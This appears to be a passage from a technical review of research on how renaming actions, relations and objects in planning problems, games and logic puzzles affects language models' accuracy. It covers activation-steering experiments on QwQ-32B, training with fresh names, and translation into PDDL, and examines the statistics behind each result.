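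The other sets also contained the word "block", where it apparently didn't give the puzzle away. Real words could have distracted the model, but invented ones like "flixate" and "grample" are less likely to have done so. The difference between 65% with random strings and 29% with invented words is therefore some evidence of contamination, since the public version uses random strings. Running the same problems with "object a" in place of "Block A" would show how much the leftover word contributed.

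QwQ-32B kept only 68% of its ordinary accuracy even when it had identified the puzzle. The researchers left the random strings out of the rest of the analysis because a model that immediately translates the problem has little need to work out what the new names mean.

### How a model represents a word

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In QwQ-32B, each vector has 5,120 numbers and passes through 64 layers of computation. Each layer adjusts the vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. The intermediate results are the model's internal activations.

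Before the first layer, a token has the same vector wherever it appears. After a few layers, the vector also depends on the context, so "attack" in a story about a war and "attack" in a Mystery problem have different activations. The model's parameters stay fixed while it reasons, but it keeps adding to its text, which changes the activations for each new mention of a word.

To compare two vectors u and v, researchers usually measure the angle between them with cosine similarity:

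cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) has a similarity of 1 with (6, 8) and 0 with (4, −3).

The group adapted its method from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, a study of how word vectors change when a prompt gives words new roles. Park and colleagues placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. After enough text, the words' vectors formed a grid too. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly order remained the strongest pattern in the vectors, and the new order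 appeared as a weaker one. This agrees with the idea that related words are harder to reinterpret, though in this simpler task the model still learned to predict the next day well.

### A vector for each action

To follow the action "pick up" through QwQ-32B's reasoning, the group looked for every mention of its current name, such as "attack", in a short stretch of text ending at token T. They did this for a batch of about 40 attempts at once, because one attempt might mention the action only a few times. They then averaged the activations at those mentions:

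r(a, N, L, T) = average activation at layer L over mentions of action a, under names N, near token T.

The group repeated this every 200 tokens and at every layer, and did the same for the relations.

These averages have a lot in common just because they all come from the same kind of text. To isolate what is specific to one action, the group subtracted the mean of all four actions, a step called centring. With L and T fixed, the centred vector is

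c(a, N) = r(a, N) − ¼ [r(a₁, N) + r(a₂, N) + r(a₃, N) + r(a₄, N)].

For example, suppose two actions had the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their large shared component makes them look almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

The last step was to average the centred vectors across sets of names:

m(a) = average of c(a, N) over all sets of names N.

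"Attack", "plant" and "whisper" all stand for picking up a block. If each word keeps some of its own meaning, those parts should largely cancel out, leaving whatever the vectors share because the words stand for the same action.

### Vectors for the same action become more alike

The vectors for the same action under different names became more similar over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, and then the similarity levelled off. In a two-dimensional plot, the action vectors from a deep layer (layer 40) formed clusters by action. "Attack" was near the other words for picking up and away from the words for stacking. At layer 10 the clusters had not yet formed.

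The levelling off usually came when the model moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. According to the group's reading of the reasoning, QwQ-32B first compares the starting state with the goal, then works backwards from the goal or tries out actions to see where they lead. This exploration fills about half of the text. In the rest, the model builds plans, checks them and rebuilds them when they break a rule.

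Kharlapenko and colleagues also report that the vectors for different actions grew increasingly dissimilar, which they take as a sign that the model actively separates the actions. Much of this follows from centring. The four averaged vectors m(a₁), …, m(a₄) add up to zero, so for any vector u,

u · m(a₁) + u · m(a₂) + u · m(a₃) + u · m(a₄) = 0.

If the four vectors have similar lengths, the four cosine similarities also add up to about zero. When the similarity to the matching action rises to 0.6, the other three would then have to average about −0.2, so the growing dissimilarity to the other actions would follow from the growing similarity to the matching one.

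The convergence could also have a simpler cause than a better grasp of the rules. Once the model writes out plans, each action's name appears in a typical context. The word for picking up comes before the word for stacking, and the word for putting down comes after the word for unstacking. Activations depend on the surrounding text, so words in matching positions might get similar vectors for that reason alone. Knowing which actions can follow which is only part of understanding Blocksworld.

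The model's vectors also changed during reasoning when the problems used ordinary names. The vector for "pick up" at first had almost no similarity to the averaged vector from the renamed problems, but it became more similar as the model reasoned. The group infers that this adaptation is a normal part of reasoning and not just a response to strange words.

Similar convergence appeared in Llama Nemotron, in two versions of the open model Seed-OSS-36B, and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The DeepSeek model solved only 8% of the problems under PlanBench's Mystery names, so a model can evidently develop these shared vectors and still fail nearly every time.

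### Inserting late vectors early

The model might produce similar vectors as it reasons but never use them. To test this, the group changed the model's activations, a technique called steering, and observed the effect on its answers. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for instance, adding or subtracting a vector made reasoning models backtrack more or less often.

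Kharlapenko and colleagues collected vectors at 7,000 tokens from 40 problems that QwQ-32B had solved. They then took the openings of its attempts at 100 other problems. Wherever the text between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 mentioned an action or relation, they mixed the late vector v into the activation h at one chosen layer:

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v.

They rescaled the result to the original length of h, so that only the direction changed, and let the model continue. If the late vectors contain useful information about the puzzle, the model should be more accurate when it has them early.

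On problems with PlanBench's Mystery names, accuracy rose from 33% to 43% with vectors from the same set of names, and to 44% with vectors averaged across sets. These are the most favourable results. For each set of names, the group reports the best of four layers, and with 100 problems a ten-point gain is about one and a half standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The averages over 14 sets of names are more reliable. The table gives the change in percentage points.

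| Vectors inserted | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Layer 40 | Layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same names | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Averaged across names | +1.8 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Random | −0.4 | – | – | – |

All eight changes with real vectors are positive. Three are statistically significant at the 0.05 level: both at layer 20, and the one with averaged vectors at layer 40. None would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. The largest change, 1.8 points, is about 25 extra solutions in 1,400 attempts. It is 2.2 points better than the result with random vectors, but that difference has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points.

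The averaged vectors did better than the name-specific ones at every layer, which suggests that the part the names have in common is what helps. The average includes the set of names under test, but that set contributes only a fourteenth of it.

Two other results complicate this interpretation. In the first ten layers, even random vectors raised accuracy. The group attributes this to early layers still carrying the everyday meanings of the words, so that scrambling those meanings removes a source of confusion. Because the rules and the text stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that misleading words interfere with the reasoning.

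The group also gave words the vectors for other actions, for example by inserting the vector for stacking at the word for picking up. In the middle layers this reduced accuracy, as expected if the vectors carry the actions' roles. From layer 30 on, it improved accuracy about as much as the correct vectors did. The group ran this check on fewer layers and sets of names, and says that the gains in the later layers need explaining. Until they are explained, the significant result at layer 40 is weak evidence that the model benefits from knowing which action is which.

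### Replacing and removing the vectors

A second experiment replaced the activations for each action and relation completely. Between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, and in every layer up to a chosen one, the group put in a vector built from the averages:

v(a) = M + s·m(a).

M is the overall mean for all the actions, m(a) is the part specific to action a, and s is the weight given to that part. Relations have their own mean. This removes most of what is specific to a word like "attack" and leaves what it shares with the other names for the pick-up action. For comparison, the group swapped the vectors so that each action got another action's vector.

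QwQ-32B did better with the correct vectors than with the swapped ones, which supports the idea that the averages carry each action's role. But it also kept reasonable accuracy when every action got the same vector, so it evidently didn't depend heavily on these activations in this stretch of text. The rules were still in the prompt, and the model could use them again once the replacement ended at token 4,000. Its accuracy with the averaged vectors is therefore weak evidence that those vectors contain everything it needs.

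In the third experiment, the group tried to undo the adaptation by subtracting each action's own vector over the same stretch of text. Accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with swapped vectors in layers 10 to 20 (2.3 standard errors) and 2.9 points lower in layers 10 to 30 (2.7 standard errors). This evidence is a little stronger than the evidence from inserting vectors.

The experiments make it likely that the adapted vectors play some part in solving renamed problems, but a gain of under two points can't account for much of the gap between a model that solves a third of them and one that solves none. The true effect might be larger than these crude changes show, since the group altered only a short stretch of the reasoning, which often ran to 15,000 tokens or more. All the steering results come from one model and one small domain, with four actions, five relations and four blocks in every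 problem. A domain with dozens of actions may not have such a neat set of shared vectors.

### The base model shows the same change

The group also gave QwQ-32B's reasoning to Qwen2.5-32B, the standard model QwQ-32B came from, and measured Qwen2.5-32B's activations. Its vectors converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. Yet on its own, Qwen2.5-32B had solved none of the problems with PlanBench's Mystery names.

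Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models in general adapt their vectors to context, but reasoning models write the long text that produces the adaptation. Qwen2.5-32B's output is consistent with this, at about 1,400 tokens per renamed problem, far fewer than the 7,000 at which the vectors settle. *Reasoning as State Transition* reports a similar pattern in models at different stages of training. Later training only slightly improved a model's initial representations, but these shifted continuously as the model wrote out its reasoning.

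Reasoning length can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 8,500 tokens and developed similar vectors but solved only 8% of the problems. A model must also use the representations it develops. Steering the base model with vectors from QwQ-32B's reasoning produced no noticeable improvement, but this wasn't a fair test because the base model tended to break down on such long texts.

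Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested more directly whether models can use the representations they form. As Park and colleagues had done, they showed standard open models a walk through words arranged on a hidden grid. They then gave examples of a simple rule, such as moving two places down. The models' vectors reflected the grid, but the models applied the rule correctly at most about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% on the smaller grid when the prompt stated each word's position. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models tested scored almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid.

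Mystery Blocksworld is closer to the version with stated positions, because its prompt states every rule. A model that fails to use its adapted vectors can still check a precondition in the prompt. This may be why reasoning models do well on renamed problems but struggle with hidden grids, and why QwQ-32B coped when the group overwrote its vectors.

Other work suggests that reasoning training teaches models to use representations they already have. According to *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector taken from a base model made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but did not make the base model itself do so.

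Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of the training by steering a base model as it answered mathematics problems. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, a program identified the kind of reasoning step the reasoning model was taking and added a matching vector to the base model's activations. This closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained directly with reinforcement learning, but only about 20% for QwQ-32B.

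QwQ-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, one of those four models, both started from Qwen2.5-32B, so the base model can't explain the difference. Venhoff and colleagues attribute it to QwQ-32B's earlier training on examples of reasoning, which may have taught it steps that the base model didn't know. They also say that their method may have failed to find the right vectors, and they tested only mathematics. If their first explanation is correct, QwQ-32B is a poor basis for concluding that reasoning models differ from standard ones mainly in how much they write.

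## August 2025 to October 2026: which part of the renaming causes the loss

Replacing every name in a planning problem changes several things at once. The new names no longer suggest what the actions do. The model also splits unfamiliar strings into different tokens, which may be harder to copy or tell apart. If every problem gets its own names, what a model learns about a name in one problem doesn't help with the next. QwQ-32B solved between 5% and 65% of the same problems depending on the new names, so it is hard to infer the cause of a loss from its size.

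Different kinds of new names can separate some of these effects.

| New names | Original words gone | Useful meaning gone | Different in every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coherent new story | yes | no | no |
| Fixed labels such as "act3" | yes | yes | no |
| Fresh labels for each problem | yes | yes | yes |

The last column matters mainly in training, because a model that receives one prompt at a time can't learn from one problem to the next. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tokenization, since a label like "act3" differs from an English word both in meaning and in how the tokenizer splits it.

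### Replacing some of the names

Most renaming tests change all the names or none. In October 2026 Debnath and colleagues replaced a growing share of the action and relation names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with short meaningless labels. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open standard model, using a PDDL prompt with no worked example.

| Names replaced | Problems solved | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
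|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

Forty problems are enough to show that complete renaming probably hurt the model, but not much more. The first and last intervals overlap slightly, but because both conditions used the same problems, the evidence depends on how many went from solved to failed or the reverse. If 11 went from solved to failed and none went the other way, a change this large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time. If 24 went from solved to failed and 13 went the other way, the most switching the totals allow, it would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

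The shape of the decline is much less certain, because neighbouring rows differ by six problems at most, and a steady decline would fit the results about as well as a sudden one. Blocksworld has nine names to replace, so 25% is about two of them. The model's accuracy had already reached its lowest point with a quarter of the names still in place. This is weak evidence that one or two familiar words are not enough for the model to recognise Blocksworld and work out the rest, since its accuracy should otherwise have held up until the last names were replaced. Debnath and colleagues rely only on the difference between the two ends of the range.

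The model failed by writing more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. It never refused to answer or declared a problem unsolvable. The experiment mixed action names with relation names, so it can't show which kind the model needed more. Running it once with only the actions renamed and once with only the relations renamed would be a simple way to find out.

Qwen 2.5-72B kept 59% of its accuracy under complete renaming, while GPT-4 kept about 3% with PDDL prompts in 2023. The newer test was easier. Its labels were short and neutral, and its prompt asked the model to think through the states. Debnath and colleagues also used easy problems. In the pool they drew from, the median shortest plan has four steps, and about one problem in eight has a goal that is already true at the start.

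The choice of problems strongly affects the scores. On separately generated sets of 40, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones. Because the two sets contain different problems, the higher score is not evidence that renaming helps. Two smaller models, Qwen 2.5-14B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, both solved 40% of the ordinary set, but on the renamed set Gemma solved 27.5% and Qwen solved none. Models that do equally well on ordinary Blocksworld can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on its words.

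### A new story in place of the old one

Meaningless labels remove both the words a model may have memorised and any help from their meaning, while a new story removes only the memorised words. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) tried both on seven planning domains in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*. In one domain, a ferry moves cars from place to place. In the new story, a squirrel jumps between trees to move nuts, and the version with meaningless labels uses names such as "action_1" and "predicate_1".

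The task also differed from the usual one, because GPT-4o had to write a Python program that could solve any problem in the domain, however large. It first described the domain in prose and wrote a strategy in pseudocode, a mixture of English and code. It tested the strategy by following the steps itself on six small practice problems, and VAL checked the resulting plans. GPT-4o then diagnosed any mistakes and revised the strategy up to five times. Finally, it turned the strategy into Python and repaired the program in a similar way.

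The table shows the average percentage of test problems solved over three complete runs.

| Domain | Original names | New story | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Gripper | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Heavy | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hiking | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| Miconic | 68 | 67 | 33 |
| Spanner | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 76 | 76 | 35 |

The new story did not lower GPT-4o's average score, but the labels lowered it by more than half. The averages for the best run in each domain are 100%, 86% and 62%.

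GPT-4o solved every problem with the squirrel and almost none with the labels, which is hard to explain if it was simply recalling a program it had memorised for the ferry domain. If words like "ferry" triggered the memory, it should have failed with both versions, because neither contains those words, and if it recognised the structure of the rules, it should have succeeded with both, because both keep that structure. It evidently used what the names meant, and a meaning it had never seen attached to these rules worked as well as the original one.

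Stein and colleagues conclude that language models can reason about strategies as long as a domain has some connection to the real world. The results could also reflect a subtler kind of recall. GPT-4o may have noticed that a squirrel carrying nuts is a lot like a ferry carrying cars, and adapted a program it knew. Drawing that analogy would take more than looking up an answer but less than inventing a strategy.

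The equal averages are partly luck. Hiking rose by 67 points while Gripper and Spanner each fell by 33. With only three runs per domain, one good or bad program can change a domain's average by up to 33 points. Stein and colleagues single out Spanner as the exception, but it may not be. GPT-4o's 33% average on Spanner with the original names came from one perfect run and two failures. If each run had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would fail about 30% of the time. The collapse in Ferry and Heavy is much more convincing, because GPT-4o solved every problem in all three runs both with the original names and with the new story.

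The labels may also have caused trouble unrelated to meaning. GPT-4o wrote its strategy from its own prose description of the domain, and it is hard to write clearly about "predicate_3". Numbered labels also look alike. The prompt for this version differed slightly too, telling the model to reproduce every name exactly.

Coherent names seem to help only if they fit the rules. The gardening words that gave QwQ-32B so much trouble belong together, but planting is unlike picking up a block. By contrast, a squirrel can carry a nut to another tree, so a reader new to that domain would guess most of its rules correctly. Nobody has run this exact test on Blocksworld, and GPT-4o would have been a poor choice for it because its programs solved only 6% of Blocksworld problems with the ordinary names.

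### Fresh names in training

A model could also learn during training to ignore names. In January 2026, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues published *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 40,000 solved problems from ten competition domains, including Blocksworld. A classical planner produced the plans and VAL checked them. The test set had 100 new problems from each domain.

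They trained a second copy of the model on renamed problems. Every problem had its own random assignment of labels such as "a_0" for an action and "o_7" for an object, so a label that meant "stack" in one problem could mean something else in the next. To avoid an abrupt change, they went through three copies of the data and raised the probability of renaming steadily from 0 to 1. The *i*-th of N training problems had new names with probability

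p(i) = (i − 1) / (N − 1).

A third copy of the model kept the original names but learned to write plans more compactly, without step numbers, brackets or an end marker. A fourth started from an early version of the third and was trained further with reinforcement learning, using VAL to score its plans.

| Domain | Ordinary | Fresh names | Compact plans | VAL as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
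| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Average | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

Of the 115 problems lost in the drop from 82.9% to 71.4%, 98 are in Maintenance, one of the ten domains. Over the other nine, the average falls from 81.2% to 79.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Belcamino and colleagues take the overall drop as confirmation that the meaning of words contributes to the model's performance. Their table supports the weaker conclusion that a model that had practised with constantly changing names did almost as well without meaningful names in nine domains out of ten.

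It is unclear why the model failed every Maintenance problem. Maintenance has the shortest problems of the ten domains, so length isn't the reason, and a score of exactly zero looks more like one systematic error than a gradual loss of understanding. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that some domains may depend on names staying the same from problem to problem. They say their design can't separate this effect from the loss of meaning, and that changes in how the model splits text into tokens may also have contributed. Training another copy with meaningless labels that stay fixed within each domain would separate the first two explanations.

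The compact format lowered the average almost as much as the fresh names did, although it changed no names. Most of that loss also came from a single domain, this time Blocksworld, where the score fell from 90% to 4%. The ordinary model's Blocksworld score had fallen from 96% to 50% and returned to 90% as training continued. Each version was trained only once, so a difference in any one domain may be an accident of when training stopped. The rise from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld with fresh names is therefore no reason to think that renaming helped.

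The order of the actions in the PDDL file may also have remained as a clue after the renaming. If that order never changed, the model could learn that the first action listed in a Blocksworld problem is always the same one, whatever its label. Shuffling the actions would remove this clue.

### New names and new rules

Belcamino and colleagues used VAL to reward the model so that it wouldn't be limited to copying the planner's solutions. For each problem, the model wrote three plans. A legal plan earned 1 if it reached the goal and 0.1 if it didn't. A plan that broke a precondition earned −0.1, and text that wasn't a plan earned 0. The training method compares each score with the average of the three. If the scores are 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so training makes only the first plan more likely. If all three plans fail in the same way, the model learns nothing, so the researchers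 started with a model that could already solve about half of the problems.

The rewarded model reached 80.1% after half a pass through the data, more than the ordinary model did after two full passes. But each pass took about five times as long, so the method didn't save time. The experiment used the original names throughout, so it doesn't show whether rewards would make a model more robust to new ones.

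All four versions then attempted 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains that were not in the training data, and solved none. With no successes in 500 attempts, the true success rate is very unlikely to be above 0.6%.

The model's actions were mostly well formed and broke preconditions relatively rarely, so it hadn't simply failed to read the new rules. But it went round in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had apparently learned to write legal moves in general, but to reach goals only in the ten domains it had practised.

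This is the clearest case so far of a model that can handle new names but not new rules. The version trained on fresh names solved all 100 Blocksworld test problems, each with labels it couldn't have memorised, but none in either new domain. A model can therefore score perfectly on renamed problems without being able to plan outside its training domains.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Belcamino and colleagues note that they tested one small model on two new domains, and that a model may need to train on many more than ten domains to learn planning skills that transfer. Their model also wrote its plans directly, whereas frontier models use long reasoning to keep most of their accuracy under random names.

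### Planning directly or translating into PDDL

A model can also leave the planning to a solver, as in Ishay and Lee's tests. If the model translates the problem into PDDL for a classical planner, any effect of renaming has to come from the translation.

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) compared the two approaches on 100 ordinary and 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems. The model read a description in prose and had to write two PDDL files, one for the general rules and one for the particular problem. Besides the description, it received only the names of the actions and what each action applies to. VAL checked the final plan against the correct rules.

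| GPT-4o | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| Plans directly | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Translates for a planner | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

GPT-4o correctly translated the renamed rules into PDDL for 70 problems but solved none when it planned by itself, so its trouble with Mystery Blocksworld came mostly from using the rules rather than reading them. A model can translate the description one sentence at a time, writing a line or two of PDDL for each, but to plan it must apply the rules repeatedly to a changing state.

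The Mystery problems came from PlanBench and are smaller than the ordinary problems, which have up to 15 blocks, so the rise from 60 to 70 doesn't mean that strange names made translation easier. But both sets use the same rigid wording for preconditions and effects, which avoids the difference in prose style between PlanBench's two versions.

That wording also made translation easy, because when a description lists every fact that an action requires, a model can copy the list into PDDL without understanding what the facts are for. The models did worse with more natural descriptions of ordinary Blocksworld. They often left out the fact that a block on top of a stack is clear, which a person would infer. Nobody can write an equally natural description of a world in which "province" and "harmony" are facts, so the tests with Mystery names include only the easy kind of translation.

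Results for other models were mixed. Meta's Llama models, even the largest, with 405 billion parameters, couldn't write PDDL that a planner could use under either set of names. Google's Gemma 2 models did poorly on the ordinary problems but almost perfectly on the renamed ones. The reasoning model o3-mini planned well by itself, and translating ordinary problems into PDDL didn't improve its results. Huang and Zhang conclude that translation is robust to renaming for models that can do it.

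Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. This time they made the renamed set from the ordinary problems, so both sets contain the same problems. With ordinary names, planning directly usually worked better than translating. After renaming, the success rate of direct planning fell sharply, while translation still worked. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of PlanBench's Mystery problems in another study, so the drop probably depends on problem size as well as the names. The comparison slightly favours translation, because some versions of the translation method gave the model up to three tries to correct errors in its PDDL.

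They then added one sentence to each problem. A typical addition requires that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block moves immediately afterwards. On ordinary Blocksworld, such sentences often halved performance. On the renamed problems, the number of successes from translation fell by at least two thirds, and the method was no longer robust.

The added sentences probably cause such a large loss because a model can no longer succeed by copying alone. To express the rule about the yellow block in PDDL, it has to invent a relation that records that the red block has just moved, and forbid every other action until the yellow one moves. To do that, it has to know which of the renamed actions count as moving a block. The study also included constraints that only change the starting state or the goal, so breaking down the renamed results by type of constraint would test this explanation.

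### Tracking a game under new names

Games can test whether a model follows rules without requiring it to plan moves toward a goal. In *general game playing*, a program receives the formal rules of a game it may never have seen. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* gave four models the rules of 35 games and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the exact resulting position.

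| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Unrelated dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Every model did worse with every kind of new name, so renaming lowers accuracy even when a model only has to keep track of a changing state, without planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 88% of its accuracy when the new names were random strings, the same share it kept on the large competition planning problems. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B kept only 20%.

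All four models scored lowest when the new names were dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest". Random strings and placeholders also remove the original meaning, so the extra loss with dictionary words is evidence that misleading names lower scores further. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points lower with dictionary words than with random strings. The random strings were only five to eight characters long, at most half the length of those in Randomized Mystery Blocksworld, and may have been easier to copy.

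Renaming lowered accuracy more as the number of moves increased. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 8.9 points lower after one move and 18.1 points lower after ten. The loss grew more slowly than it would if errors at each move were independent. A model that kept at most 91% of its accuracy after one move, and lost the same share again at each further move, would keep no more than about 63% after five, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 79%. Part of the loss may therefore come from games in which the model gets the renamed rules wrong from the start, with later moves adding less.

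Meaningful names could also cause the models to make errors. The rules of a game called *farmers* don't say that a player who acquires a new commodity loses the old one, though common sense would suggest it. The models added this rule without saying so and gave positions that were wrong under the rules as written.

### Logic puzzles with published answers

Planning problems and most games have many possible positions, so a model can't get far by remembering a few answers, but a famous logic puzzle has a single solution that anyone can find online. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, changed the names in two such puzzles, the Einstein puzzle and the Zebra puzzle. Each has five houses in a row and about fifteen clues, such as "The Norwegian lives in the first house." The solver must work out each house's colour and its occupant's nationality, drink, pet and brand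 of tobacco.

They replaced between one and all five of these categories, for instance turning drinks into hobbies. In another version they kept the categories but changed the items, so that yellow became azure. The score is the share of the 25 cells that a model fills in correctly. Placing each category's items at random scores 20% on average.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as more categories changed, to near 20% when all five were new. Rewording the clues while keeping the original items had no comparable effect, and on the Zebra puzzle it raised most models' scores.

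The change from yellow to azure is the most informative. "Azure" is an ordinary colour word, so a clue about an azure house is as clear as one about a yellow house. Yet with new items in every category, the GPT models again scored close to 20%. Neither a loss of meaning nor strange tokens can explain that score. The models had apparently been reproducing the published solution, which no longer matched the words in the puzzle. With planning programs, by contrast, a sensible new vocabulary did not lower GPT-4o's average score.

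DeepSeek-R1 did well on the Einstein puzzle with up to two categories replaced, and worse with more. Beyer and Reed found that its wrong answers had the unchanged rows filled in perfectly and mistakes only in the renamed ones. The clues tie the rows together, so a solver that worked everything out would be unlikely to confine its errors to the renamed rows. Part of R1's answer seems to have come from memory. R1 was also erratic when the puzzle had new items in the old categories, doing well on one version and poorly on two others.

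Beyer and Reed also generated thousands of new puzzles. The open standard models did about as well on the renamed famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size. On those new puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B, the best of these models, filled in 34% of the cells correctly. For these models, renaming seems to have removed the advantage of a known answer without adding much difficulty. The GPT models and R1 weren't tested on the new puzzles, so it is unclear how much of their drop in performance came from losing the remembered solution and how much from the new words.
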